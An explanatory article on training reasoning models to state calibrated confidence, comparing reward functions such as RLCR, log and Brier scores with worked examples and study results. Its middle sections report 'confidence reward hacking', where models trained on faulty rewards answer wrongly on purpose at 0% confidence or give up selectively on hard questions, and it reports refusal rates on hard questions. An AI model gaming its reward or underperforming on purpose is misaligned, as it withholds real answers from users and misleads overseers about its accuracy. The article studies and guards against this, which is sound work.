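# Training reasoning models with calibration rewards, and whether their confidence transfers to new domains

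## Calibration, and why rewarding only correct answers makes models overconfident

Calibration training methods teach a reasoning model to attach an accurate probability to each answer it gives. A doctor will treat an answer marked 95% differently from one marked 40%, which only makes sense if those probabilities match how often the model is right. The models researchers have tested mostly report near-maximum confidence whether their answers are right or wrong, and the usual way of training models to reason does little to lower it.

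### Reasoning models and their reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, each response gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

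The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of responses, say eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. If two of the eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The same advantage applies to every word in a response. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that using the group average takes less compute than the older algorithm PPO, which has to train a separate model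 to predict the expected reward.

One can get a probability from such a model by reading it off the probabilities of the generated words, or by sampling many responses and measuring how often they agree. The simplest way is to ask for a number in the response. This is stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence. It takes a single response and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

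### Three measures on ten answers

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. For example, if a model answers ten questions with the same confidence and gets six right, that confidence should have been 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
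| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared differences add up to 0.85 for the five answers at 0.9, 0.88 for the three at 0.6, and 0.58 for the two at 0.3. The total is 2.31, so the Brier score for the ten answers is 0.231.

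Because the error is squared, the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest at *q* = *p*. A penalty with this property is a proper scoring rule, meaning the model cannot reduce it on average by overstating or understating its confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.17. With real data, each group usually covers a range of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used ten ranges in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

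AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidence values are ordered. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The four correct answers at 0.9 each outrank three wrong ones and tie with the fourth, for 3.5 points each. The correct answer at 0.6 adds 2 points and the one at 0.3 adds 0.5. The total is 16.5 out of 24, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

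Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidence.

| Confidence stated on the same ten answers | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, as above | 0.231 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.240 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the correct six, 0.95 on the wrong four | 0.361 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 on every answer | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A flat confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers are right, but it doesn't show which ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If a model gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones, a threshold of 0.97 would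 catch every mistake, although the confidences are far too high overall. The Brier score penalizes both faults, but it can hide which one is present, since it gives the graded confidences nearly the same score as the flat 0.6.

A constant confidence of 0.6 is also calibrated only when the model gets 60% of the questions right. On a harder set, where it gets 30% right, the same confidence gives an ECE of 0.30. So a low ECE on the training questions may only mean that the model has learned to report the same confidence every time.

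### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are always in the position of students taking an exam where a blank answer gets no points and a guess sometimes does. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right only about once in 365 tries, but its average score is still higher than that for admitting ignorance. Their formal result is that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

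Kalai and colleagues aimed the argument mainly at benchmarks. They compare a model that signals its uncertainty and never invents facts with a similar model that always guesses when unsure, and the guesser scores higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". RLVR applies the same grading scheme during training, and Damani and colleagues make the argument about its reward directly. In the GRPO group of eight above, "I don't know" would get the same −0.58 as a confident error, while a lucky guess would get +1.73.

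Having a model state its confidence alongside its answer does not help calibration if the reward ignores the stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model states 20% or 99% confidence, and an error earns 0 in both cases. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that nothing in this objective pushes the model to lower its confidence when it is wrong.

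Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading so that the instructions state a threshold *t* and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 0.9. This grading rewards sound decisions about whether to answer, but unlike a calibration reward, it does not require the model to state the probability itself.

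### Overconfidence before and after RLVR

Much of the overconfidence exists before this training begins. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on a set of mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Commercial models of early 2025 showed similar overconfidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that stated confidence was often above 85% on wrong answers.

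Researchers can see what RLVR adds by testing the same model before and after it. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) makes this comparison for three models, and the other papers include it among their baselines. "In-domain" questions are the kind used in training, and "out-of-domain" questions are any other kind.

| Study | Model | Trained on | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | factual questions | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
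| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 (code) |

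RLVR does not always worsen ECE, since in-domain ECE fell every time. On factual questions, though, ECE fell for Damani and colleagues' model only because accuracy rose from 39.7% towards a confidence that was already too high. After RLVR, accuracy was 63.0% and ECE had fallen from 0.53 to 0.37, which is the share of answers that were still wrong. The Brier score was also 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50, as expected of a model that states close to 100% confidence in every answer, like the last row of the invented example. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose to 0.46, again the share of wrong answers.

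The same explanation applies to Fan and colleagues' in-domain result on mathematics. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every group, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives average confidence. On that assumption, average confidence was about 0.9 both before and after training, while accuracy rose from 44% to 71%. Their out-of-domain result is the exception in the table, because ECE on code fell by 0.10, more than the four-point gain in accuracy can explain. Mathematics and code both involve long derivations and checkable answers, so moving between them may be a smaller change of domain than moving from mathematics to trivia.

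Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE can drop simply because accuracy improves. They also tracked a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. During GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the model's average confidence on a 2024 olympiad-qualifying exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and this overconfidence error grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

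It is less clear why confidence rises than why it fails to fall, since the guessing argument implies only that a model will neglect its stated confidence, not inflate it. Ma and colleagues prove that, without a term that keeps responses varied, a model that maximizes correctness can end up putting all its probability on a single response. Their proof concerns the probability of the text, and we can only assume that this is linked to the confidence number written at the end. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cause overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene experiments, using a reward that favored honest probabilities. The division alone was enough to make the model overconfident, with an ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.04 without it.

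Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version. This does not contradict the table, because the study compared finished models rather than one model before and after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the long reasoning itself, in which a model tries alternatives and backtracks, and they found that calibration improved as the reasoning went on. Mei and colleagues instead found that confidence in wrong answers grew with more reasoning. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Yoon and colleagues had every model reason explicitly about its confidence before stating it. These differences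 could explain the disagreement, but neither study settles whether they do.

### From asking for confidence to rewarding it

The first attempts to improve calibration changed only the prompt. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number. These numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' word probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

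*SaySelf* (Tianyang Xu and colleagues, 2024) then trained the model's numerical confidence, using the Brier score as a reinforcement learning reward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, March 2025) treats confidence as a bet. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, whether its answer was right or wrong. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method clips confidence slightly short of 0 and 1. The model writes its answer first. The answer then stays fixed, and training updates only the confidence that follows.

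Damani and colleagues object that both methods optimize only for calibration, which can harm accuracy because a model could answer wrongly on purpose, state 0% confidence and collect a perfect calibration reward. The objection is weaker against *Rewarding Doubt*, which does not use the reward to train the answers, but for the same reason that method cannot teach the model to reason better. In July 2025 Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which trains for both correctness and calibration by subtracting the Brier score from the correctness reward.

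A model trained with calibration rewards learns to state its confidence on one kind of question, usually mathematics or factual questions, but users will ask it other kinds. Does its stated confidence stay accurate on those? And does the calibration training make it answer fewer questions correctly?

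## Choosing a reward that pays for correct answers and accurate confidence

A reward that trains answers and confidence together must be highest, on average, when the model picks the answer most likely to be correct and reports its true chance of being right. Any proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence. Whether the answer more likely to be correct also earns a higher reward depends on the rule and its weight, and some natural choices reward a model for deliberately getting hard questions wrong.

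### Why the Brier score is not enough

Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *S*(*q*, *c*) be a scoring rule's penalty for a stated confidence *q*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is *p* *S*(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *S*(*q*, 0). Under a proper rule, this average is lowest at *q* = *p*. For the Brier score, the average is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals the formula in the previous section, (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

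Honesty removes only the first term. The second, *p*(1 − *p*), is the average penalty an honest model still receives for being unsure. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. An honest model that is certain to be wrong therefore receives the same zero penalty as one that is certain to be right, so the Brier score alone cannot train a model to answer correctly.

An answer the model has already written is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that *p* describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power.

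### What RLCR pays

RLCR adds a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which makes the reward *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Raising the stated confidence from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.01 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.19 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only when the answer is more than 95% likely to be right.

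A model that reports its confidence honestly earns the bonus with probability *p* and loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average for its uncertainty, so its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p* from 0 to 1. Damani and colleagues state this as a theorem in two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is less than *p*² for any answer that could be correct.

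However, the slope of *p*² is 2*p*, so the incentive to improve is weak on questions the model usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. Under plain RLVR, either improvement adds 0.10.

The theorem extends to other scoring rules and other bonuses. With a bonus of *λ*, the honest model expects *λp* − *p* *S*(*p*, 1) − (1 − *p*) *S*(*p*, 0). When *p* rises a little, the stated confidence rises with it, but that shift has no first-order effect, because an honest confidence already minimizes the penalty. What remains is a slope of *λ* − [*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0)]. Better answers therefore never lower the expected reward if

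*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ *λ* for every *p*.

The left side is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at confidence *p*. It is positive at low confidence, where a right answer contradicts the reported confidence, and the bonus has to offset it. For the Brier score it equals 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is the smallest that works. This is why its slope starts at zero. A bonus of 2 would raise the slope to 1 + 2*p* and make answers that are unlikely to be correct worth improving, but calibration would count for half as much relative to correctness.

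### When a deliberate error pays more

The log score charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but the extra penalty for being right is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite bonus can cover it. With a bonus of 1, an honest model's expected reward is

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model that writes an answer it knows is false and states 0% confidence earns exactly 0. It therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever an honest attempt would have less than about a 0.65 chance of being correct.

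The Brier score causes the same problem if its weight is too high. With a weight of 2, the honest model's expected reward is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative below *p* = 0.5.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Bonus and log score | Bonus and doubled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
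| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They warn that a model may give up only on the questions where doing so earns more reward. If it improves on the others at the same time, overall accuracy can rise and developers may never notice the hacking.

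Under the two faulty rewards, expected reward falls as *p* rises from zero, reaches its lowest value at a turning point of 0.27 for the log score and 0.25 for the doubled Brier score, and then climbs. Between the turning point and the break-even point, for example at *p* = 0.4, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, but small improvements to the attempt still raise expected reward. A model there would have to find the deliberate error by chance during training. Below the turning point, every small step towards a worse answer raises expected reward.

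Developers can still use the log score if they limit the confidence range. If confidence stays between 0.01 and 0.99, a correct answer can score at most ln 99, or about 4.6, below a wrong answer given with the same confidence. A bonus of 4.6 for correct answers offsets this gap, as does a bonus of 1 with the log score weighted at about 0.22. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also use the log score but need no bonus because their training keeps the answers fixed.

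### Three training runs that test the theory

Damani and colleagues used a small task to test whether training would lead a model to give answers that are certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence. The task has five options, each with its own unknown probability. The model sees between zero and five past draws, predicts the next one and states its confidence. Even the best guess is often wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of these puzzles, once with the Brier score and once with the log score. The Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. The log version had perfect calibration but 0% accuracy, because on nearly every puzzle it answered "−1", which is not one of the options, with 0% confidence.

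The prompt made that easy by stating that the model could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. The experiment therefore shows that a model will avoid answering when the reward favours it and the prompt explains how, but not that the model would discover this option on its own.

Damani and colleagues also compared the two rewards on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that come with several paragraphs and require the model to combine facts from two of them. The log score did not cause a collapse this time. It gave an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier score. They conclude that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. The HotpotQA prompt also did not mention an exit. In addition, the test could have missed selective hacking. Two thirds of the training questions lacked one or both of the key paragraphs, but the test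 questions included both, so a model that had learned to give up when information was missing would have had little reason to do so on the test.

Damani and colleagues also tried dropping the correctness bonus altogether. They continued training an RLVR-trained model with the Brier score as the only reward, applied to the whole response. Accuracy fell to 0% as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues saw the same collapse in every run that used only a scoring rule, with final accuracy of 1% or less. Damani and colleagues could prevent the collapse by training only the text that follows the answer.

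### From abstention thresholds to the Brier reward

Another way to discourage guessing is to reward the model for saying "I don't know". In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and "I don't know" a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% and abstain when it is below. This reward doesn't train the model to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance, since it should answer in both cases, or a 5% chance from a 45% chance, since it should abstain in both.

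Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward as a baseline, then tested it by telling it never to abstain and measuring its stated confidence. On HotpotQA, it matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.1%, but its ECE was 0.31 and RLCR's was 0.03. On six other datasets, its ECE was 0.35 and RLCR's was 0.21. RLVR's ECE was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets, so the abstention reward helped somewhat. The baseline was at a disadvantage because it never practised stating a number, but this is a limitation of the reward itself, since a fixed reward for abstaining teaches only one threshold.

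In Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme from the previous section, abstaining earns nothing, an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and the threshold *t* can vary. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to train on this scheme directly. They drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training example, stated the threshold and the scoring rules in the prompt, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

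Training with random thresholds did not work. On a 2024 olympiad-qualifying exam, the model's rates of refusal and error hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. The model refused too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty, and was often less accurate there than a model trained the ordinary way. It also made errors at *t* = 1, where it should answer only if certain. Wu and colleagues say the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy. Each response also provides little information, since it shows only whether the model would answer at one threshold.

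Wu and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* and grade it at every threshold *t*. The grader treats the model as answering when *t* is at most *q* and as abstaining when *t* is higher. Before averaging the rewards across thresholds, they multiply each one by 2(1 − *t*) and add 2*t* − 1, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. Answering still has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *t*, but the penalty for an error no longer grows without bound as *t* approaches 1.

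Now let all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally. The model "answers" on a share *q* of them, which contributes +*q* if the answer is right and −*q* if it is wrong. It "abstains" on the rest, which contributes the integral of 2*t* − 1 from *q* to 1, or *q* − *q*². The totals are

right: *q* + *q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

wrong: −*q* + *q* − *q*² = −*q*²

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. An RLCR model is in effect scored on Kalai and colleagues' exam at all thresholds at once, and its stated confidence determines which questions it would attempt at each one. A user can then choose a threshold later without retraining the model.

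Without the rescaling, averaging the original rewards gives a right answer a reward of *q* and a wrong one *q* + ln(1 − *q*). The penalty for an error at 99% confidence is then 3.6 instead of 0.98, because strict thresholds count for more. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a clipped log score with a bonus for correctness. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how much each threshold matters. The model they trained on mathematics with this approach matched the calibration error of much larger commercial models on factual questions.

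### A general test for reward functions

In RLCR, the bonus for a correct answer is the same at every confidence *q*. Tan and colleagues instead let the reward be any function *f*(*q*) when the answer is right and any function *g*(*q*) when it is wrong, and ask which pairs reward both honesty and effort.

A model that is right with probability *p* and states *q* expects *p* *f*(*q*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*q*). For honesty to be optimal, the slope of this expression with respect to *q* must be zero at *q* = *p*:

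*p* *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0.

This means that when the stated confidence *q* rises slightly, the gain for a right answer and the loss for a wrong one must be in the ratio (1 − *q*) to *q*. At 90% confidence, for example, a small increase must lower the reward for a wrong answer nine times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. RLCR satisfies this condition because its gain is 2(1 − *q*) and its loss is 2*q*. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer must also never fall, and the reward for a wrong one must never rise.

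The reward must also encourage the model to become more accurate. The honest model's expected reward has slope *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), so greater accuracy increases it as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap between the two never narrows as confidence increases, so checking it at zero confidence is enough. RLCR passes narrowly because both rewards are 0 there. The doubled Brier score fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The unclipped log score also fails because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

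Tan and colleagues prove that the pairs that pass are exactly the weighted averages of Kalai and colleagues' threshold rewards, apart from added constants that must not favour wrong answers. They also show that if a model can state only whole percentages, its best report is one of the two nearest to its true chance of being correct, so rounding does little harm.

For developers who want a model to decline hopeless questions, Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting *f*(*s*) from the reward for right answers and *g*(*s*) from the reward for wrong ones, which reverses the incentive for effort below a chosen level *s*. With RLCR, however, declining earns more than attempting until *p* reaches 2*s*. If *s* = 0.3, for example, the honest expected reward becomes (*p* − 0.3)², and a refusal with zero confidence, which counts as an error, earns 0.09. An attempt earns more than that only when *p* exceeds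 0.6. A developer who wants refusals below 30% would have to set *s* to 0.15.

### Which rewards the models hacked

Tan and colleagues then trained three small models with rewards that pass the test and rewards that fail it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath), HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA. They trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B on the modified HotpotQA alone. To make the modified version, they removed two paragraphs from each question. A third of the questions lost only irrelevant text (easy), a third lost one of the two key paragraphs (medium), and a third lost both (hard).

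The "Brier-log hybrid" below is the average over thresholds without rescaling. The light log score has a weight of 0.19, which is low enough to be safe on Tan and colleagues' confidence scale. The numbers are accuracy on test questions of the kind used in training.

| Reward | BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | Modified HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | Modified HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | DeepMath, Qwen3-4B |
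|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| RLCR | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 70.5% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8% | 26.4% | 64.4% | 40.1% | 41.0% | 74.2% |
| Bonus and light log score | 66.6% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 41.9% | 43.2% | 77.7% |
| Bonus and log score (hackable) | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 78.7% |
| Bonus and doubled Brier score (hackable) | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% | 37.0% | 69.1% |

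On DeepMath, both hackable rewards reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to zero. On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier score lowered accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, from 21.0% under the correctness-only reward to 9.6%, than on easy ones, from 62.7% to 53.0%. At the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, although no prompt had offered it a reward for doing so.

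Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs, but their results suggest that it depends on how many of the questions a model can learn to answer. The hackable rewards did little damage where a model could learn to answer most of them (BigMath, the original HotpotQA, and DeepMath for Qwen3-4B). They did the most damage where no reward raised accuracy above 44%. We would expect this from the break-even points of 0.5 and 0.65, since a model that can exceed them on most questions has more to gain from trying. Gemma 4 fits this pattern only partly. The doubled Brier score cut its accuracy on hard questions from 16.9% to 6.7%, but its accuracy was 18.1% with the log score, which should be more dangerous. Gemma trained for only 60 steps, compared with 500 for Qwen2.5-3B.

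Qwen3-4B's results also show that a test with only easy questions can miss selective hacking. With the log score, its accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 62.8% on easy questions, but from 43.4% to 26.3% on medium ones. Damani and colleagues tested their model only on easy questions, with both key paragraphs present, so its 2.6-point loss with the log score does not rule out a larger loss on questions with missing information.

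Two columns need to be read with caution. In the Qwen3-4B runs on DeepMath, the model often broke the required output format, which lowered its measured accuracy, so the low figure for the correctness-only reward is weak evidence about the reward itself. On the modified HotpotQA, three of the first Qwen2.5-3B runs, including the one with RLCR, got stuck at about 10% confidence. The model's output expressed certainty in the answer but gave the confidence as "10", apparently on a scale from 0 to 10. Tan and colleagues reran these three and reported the new results. Because results vary so much between runs, a difference of a point or two between safe rewards is weak evidence that one is better.

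The hybrid's shortfall on DeepMath is too large to dismiss that way. Although the hybrid passes the theoretical test, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 26.4% accuracy with it, against 42.4% with the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that a harsh penalty for overconfidence pushes the model towards low-confidence responses, which are less often right, leaving it fewer correct solutions to learn from. The slope of the expected reward also suggests that the hybrid gives the model less incentive to improve when it rarely succeeds, and the model solved only 16% of the DeepMath problems before this training. At a 10% chance of success, a small improvement in that chance raises the expected reward about a tenth as much under the hybrid as under the correctness-only reward, and about half as much as under RLCR.

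The weak incentive on long shots may also explain how often models refuse to answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B declined 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, as judged by another language model. The correctness-only reward reduced this to 6%, the light log score to 9% and RLCR only to 25%, while the hackable log score raised it to 66%. Under RLCR, replacing a refusal with a guess that has a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 on average, so the model has little incentive to stop refusing. These refusals lowered its accuracy on the hard questions by about two points. Gemma declined only 3% of the hard questions after RLCR, so it does not follow this pattern.

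### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Among the rewards that pass the test, developers can still choose whether to penalize overstated or understated confidence more. RLCR applies the same penalty, (*q* − *p*)², to overstating confidence as to understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues constructed an overconfident family of rewards, which penalizes understatement more, and an underconfident family, which penalizes overstatement more. In each family, a parameter *k* sets the strength of the asymmetry. As *k* grows, the overconfident family approaches the correctness-only reward, and the underconfident family approaches the Brier-log hybrid.

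The table shows what a misstatement of 0.2 costs a model whose true chance is 0.7, followed by the results for Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +0.32 | 0.32 |
| Overconfident, *k* = 1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +0.18 | 0.18 |
| Overconfident, *k* = 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
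| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Underconfident, *k* = 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.01 | 0.05 |

Confidence mostly shifts in the predicted direction, but only relative to the other rewards. On the original HotpotQA, the same model stayed overconfident under every reward, by 0.33 with the correctness-only reward, 0.12 with RLCR and 0.11 with the hybrid. Most of the improvement comes from adding a penalty for misstated confidence and giving it noticeable weight. Beyond the overconfident reward with *k* = 4, calibration error generally levels off, and moving further towards underconfidence mainly risks lowering accuracy.

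The average gap between confidence and accuracy can also be small because larger gaps in opposite directions offset each other. RLCR's model on BigMath was overconfident by only 0.02 overall, but it was underconfident by 0.09 on the easiest third of the problems and overconfident by 0.19 on the hardest third.

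## Setting up the training run

A reward can only rank responses that the model produces. Those responses depend on the output format, the training questions, the update rule and the model's behavior before training. RLCR starts from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained to predict text but not to hold a conversation.

### What the model writes

Damani and colleagues prompt the model to give its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order. Because the answer comes before the analysis, the model has a specific answer to examine. For HotpotQA, they also tell the model to name specific uncertainties and mention other approaches that could lead to a different answer, but not to suggest corrections. The mathematics prompt is shorter because these instructions brought no extra benefit there.

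One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which the accompanying paragraphs don't state. The model trained with RLCR inferred from his French and Italian films that he was French, noted in its analysis that the text didn't state this, and gave 40% confidence. The model trained with RLVR answered "American".

The analysis improves calibration, but less than the reward does. When Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while the average response shrank from 249 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words). Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

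A program has to find the answer and the confidence in the text before it can score them. A response therefore earns a separate format reward if it contains all four parts, correctly marked and in the right order. This reward has the same weight as the calibration reward.

### One question, four responses

For each question, the model samples 32 responses. The table shows how advantages are calculated, using four invented responses. The last column gives the advantage under plain RLVR. Both advantage columns omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as RLCR does.

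| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | RLVR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.785 | +0.5 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.465 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.265 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.985 | −0.5 |

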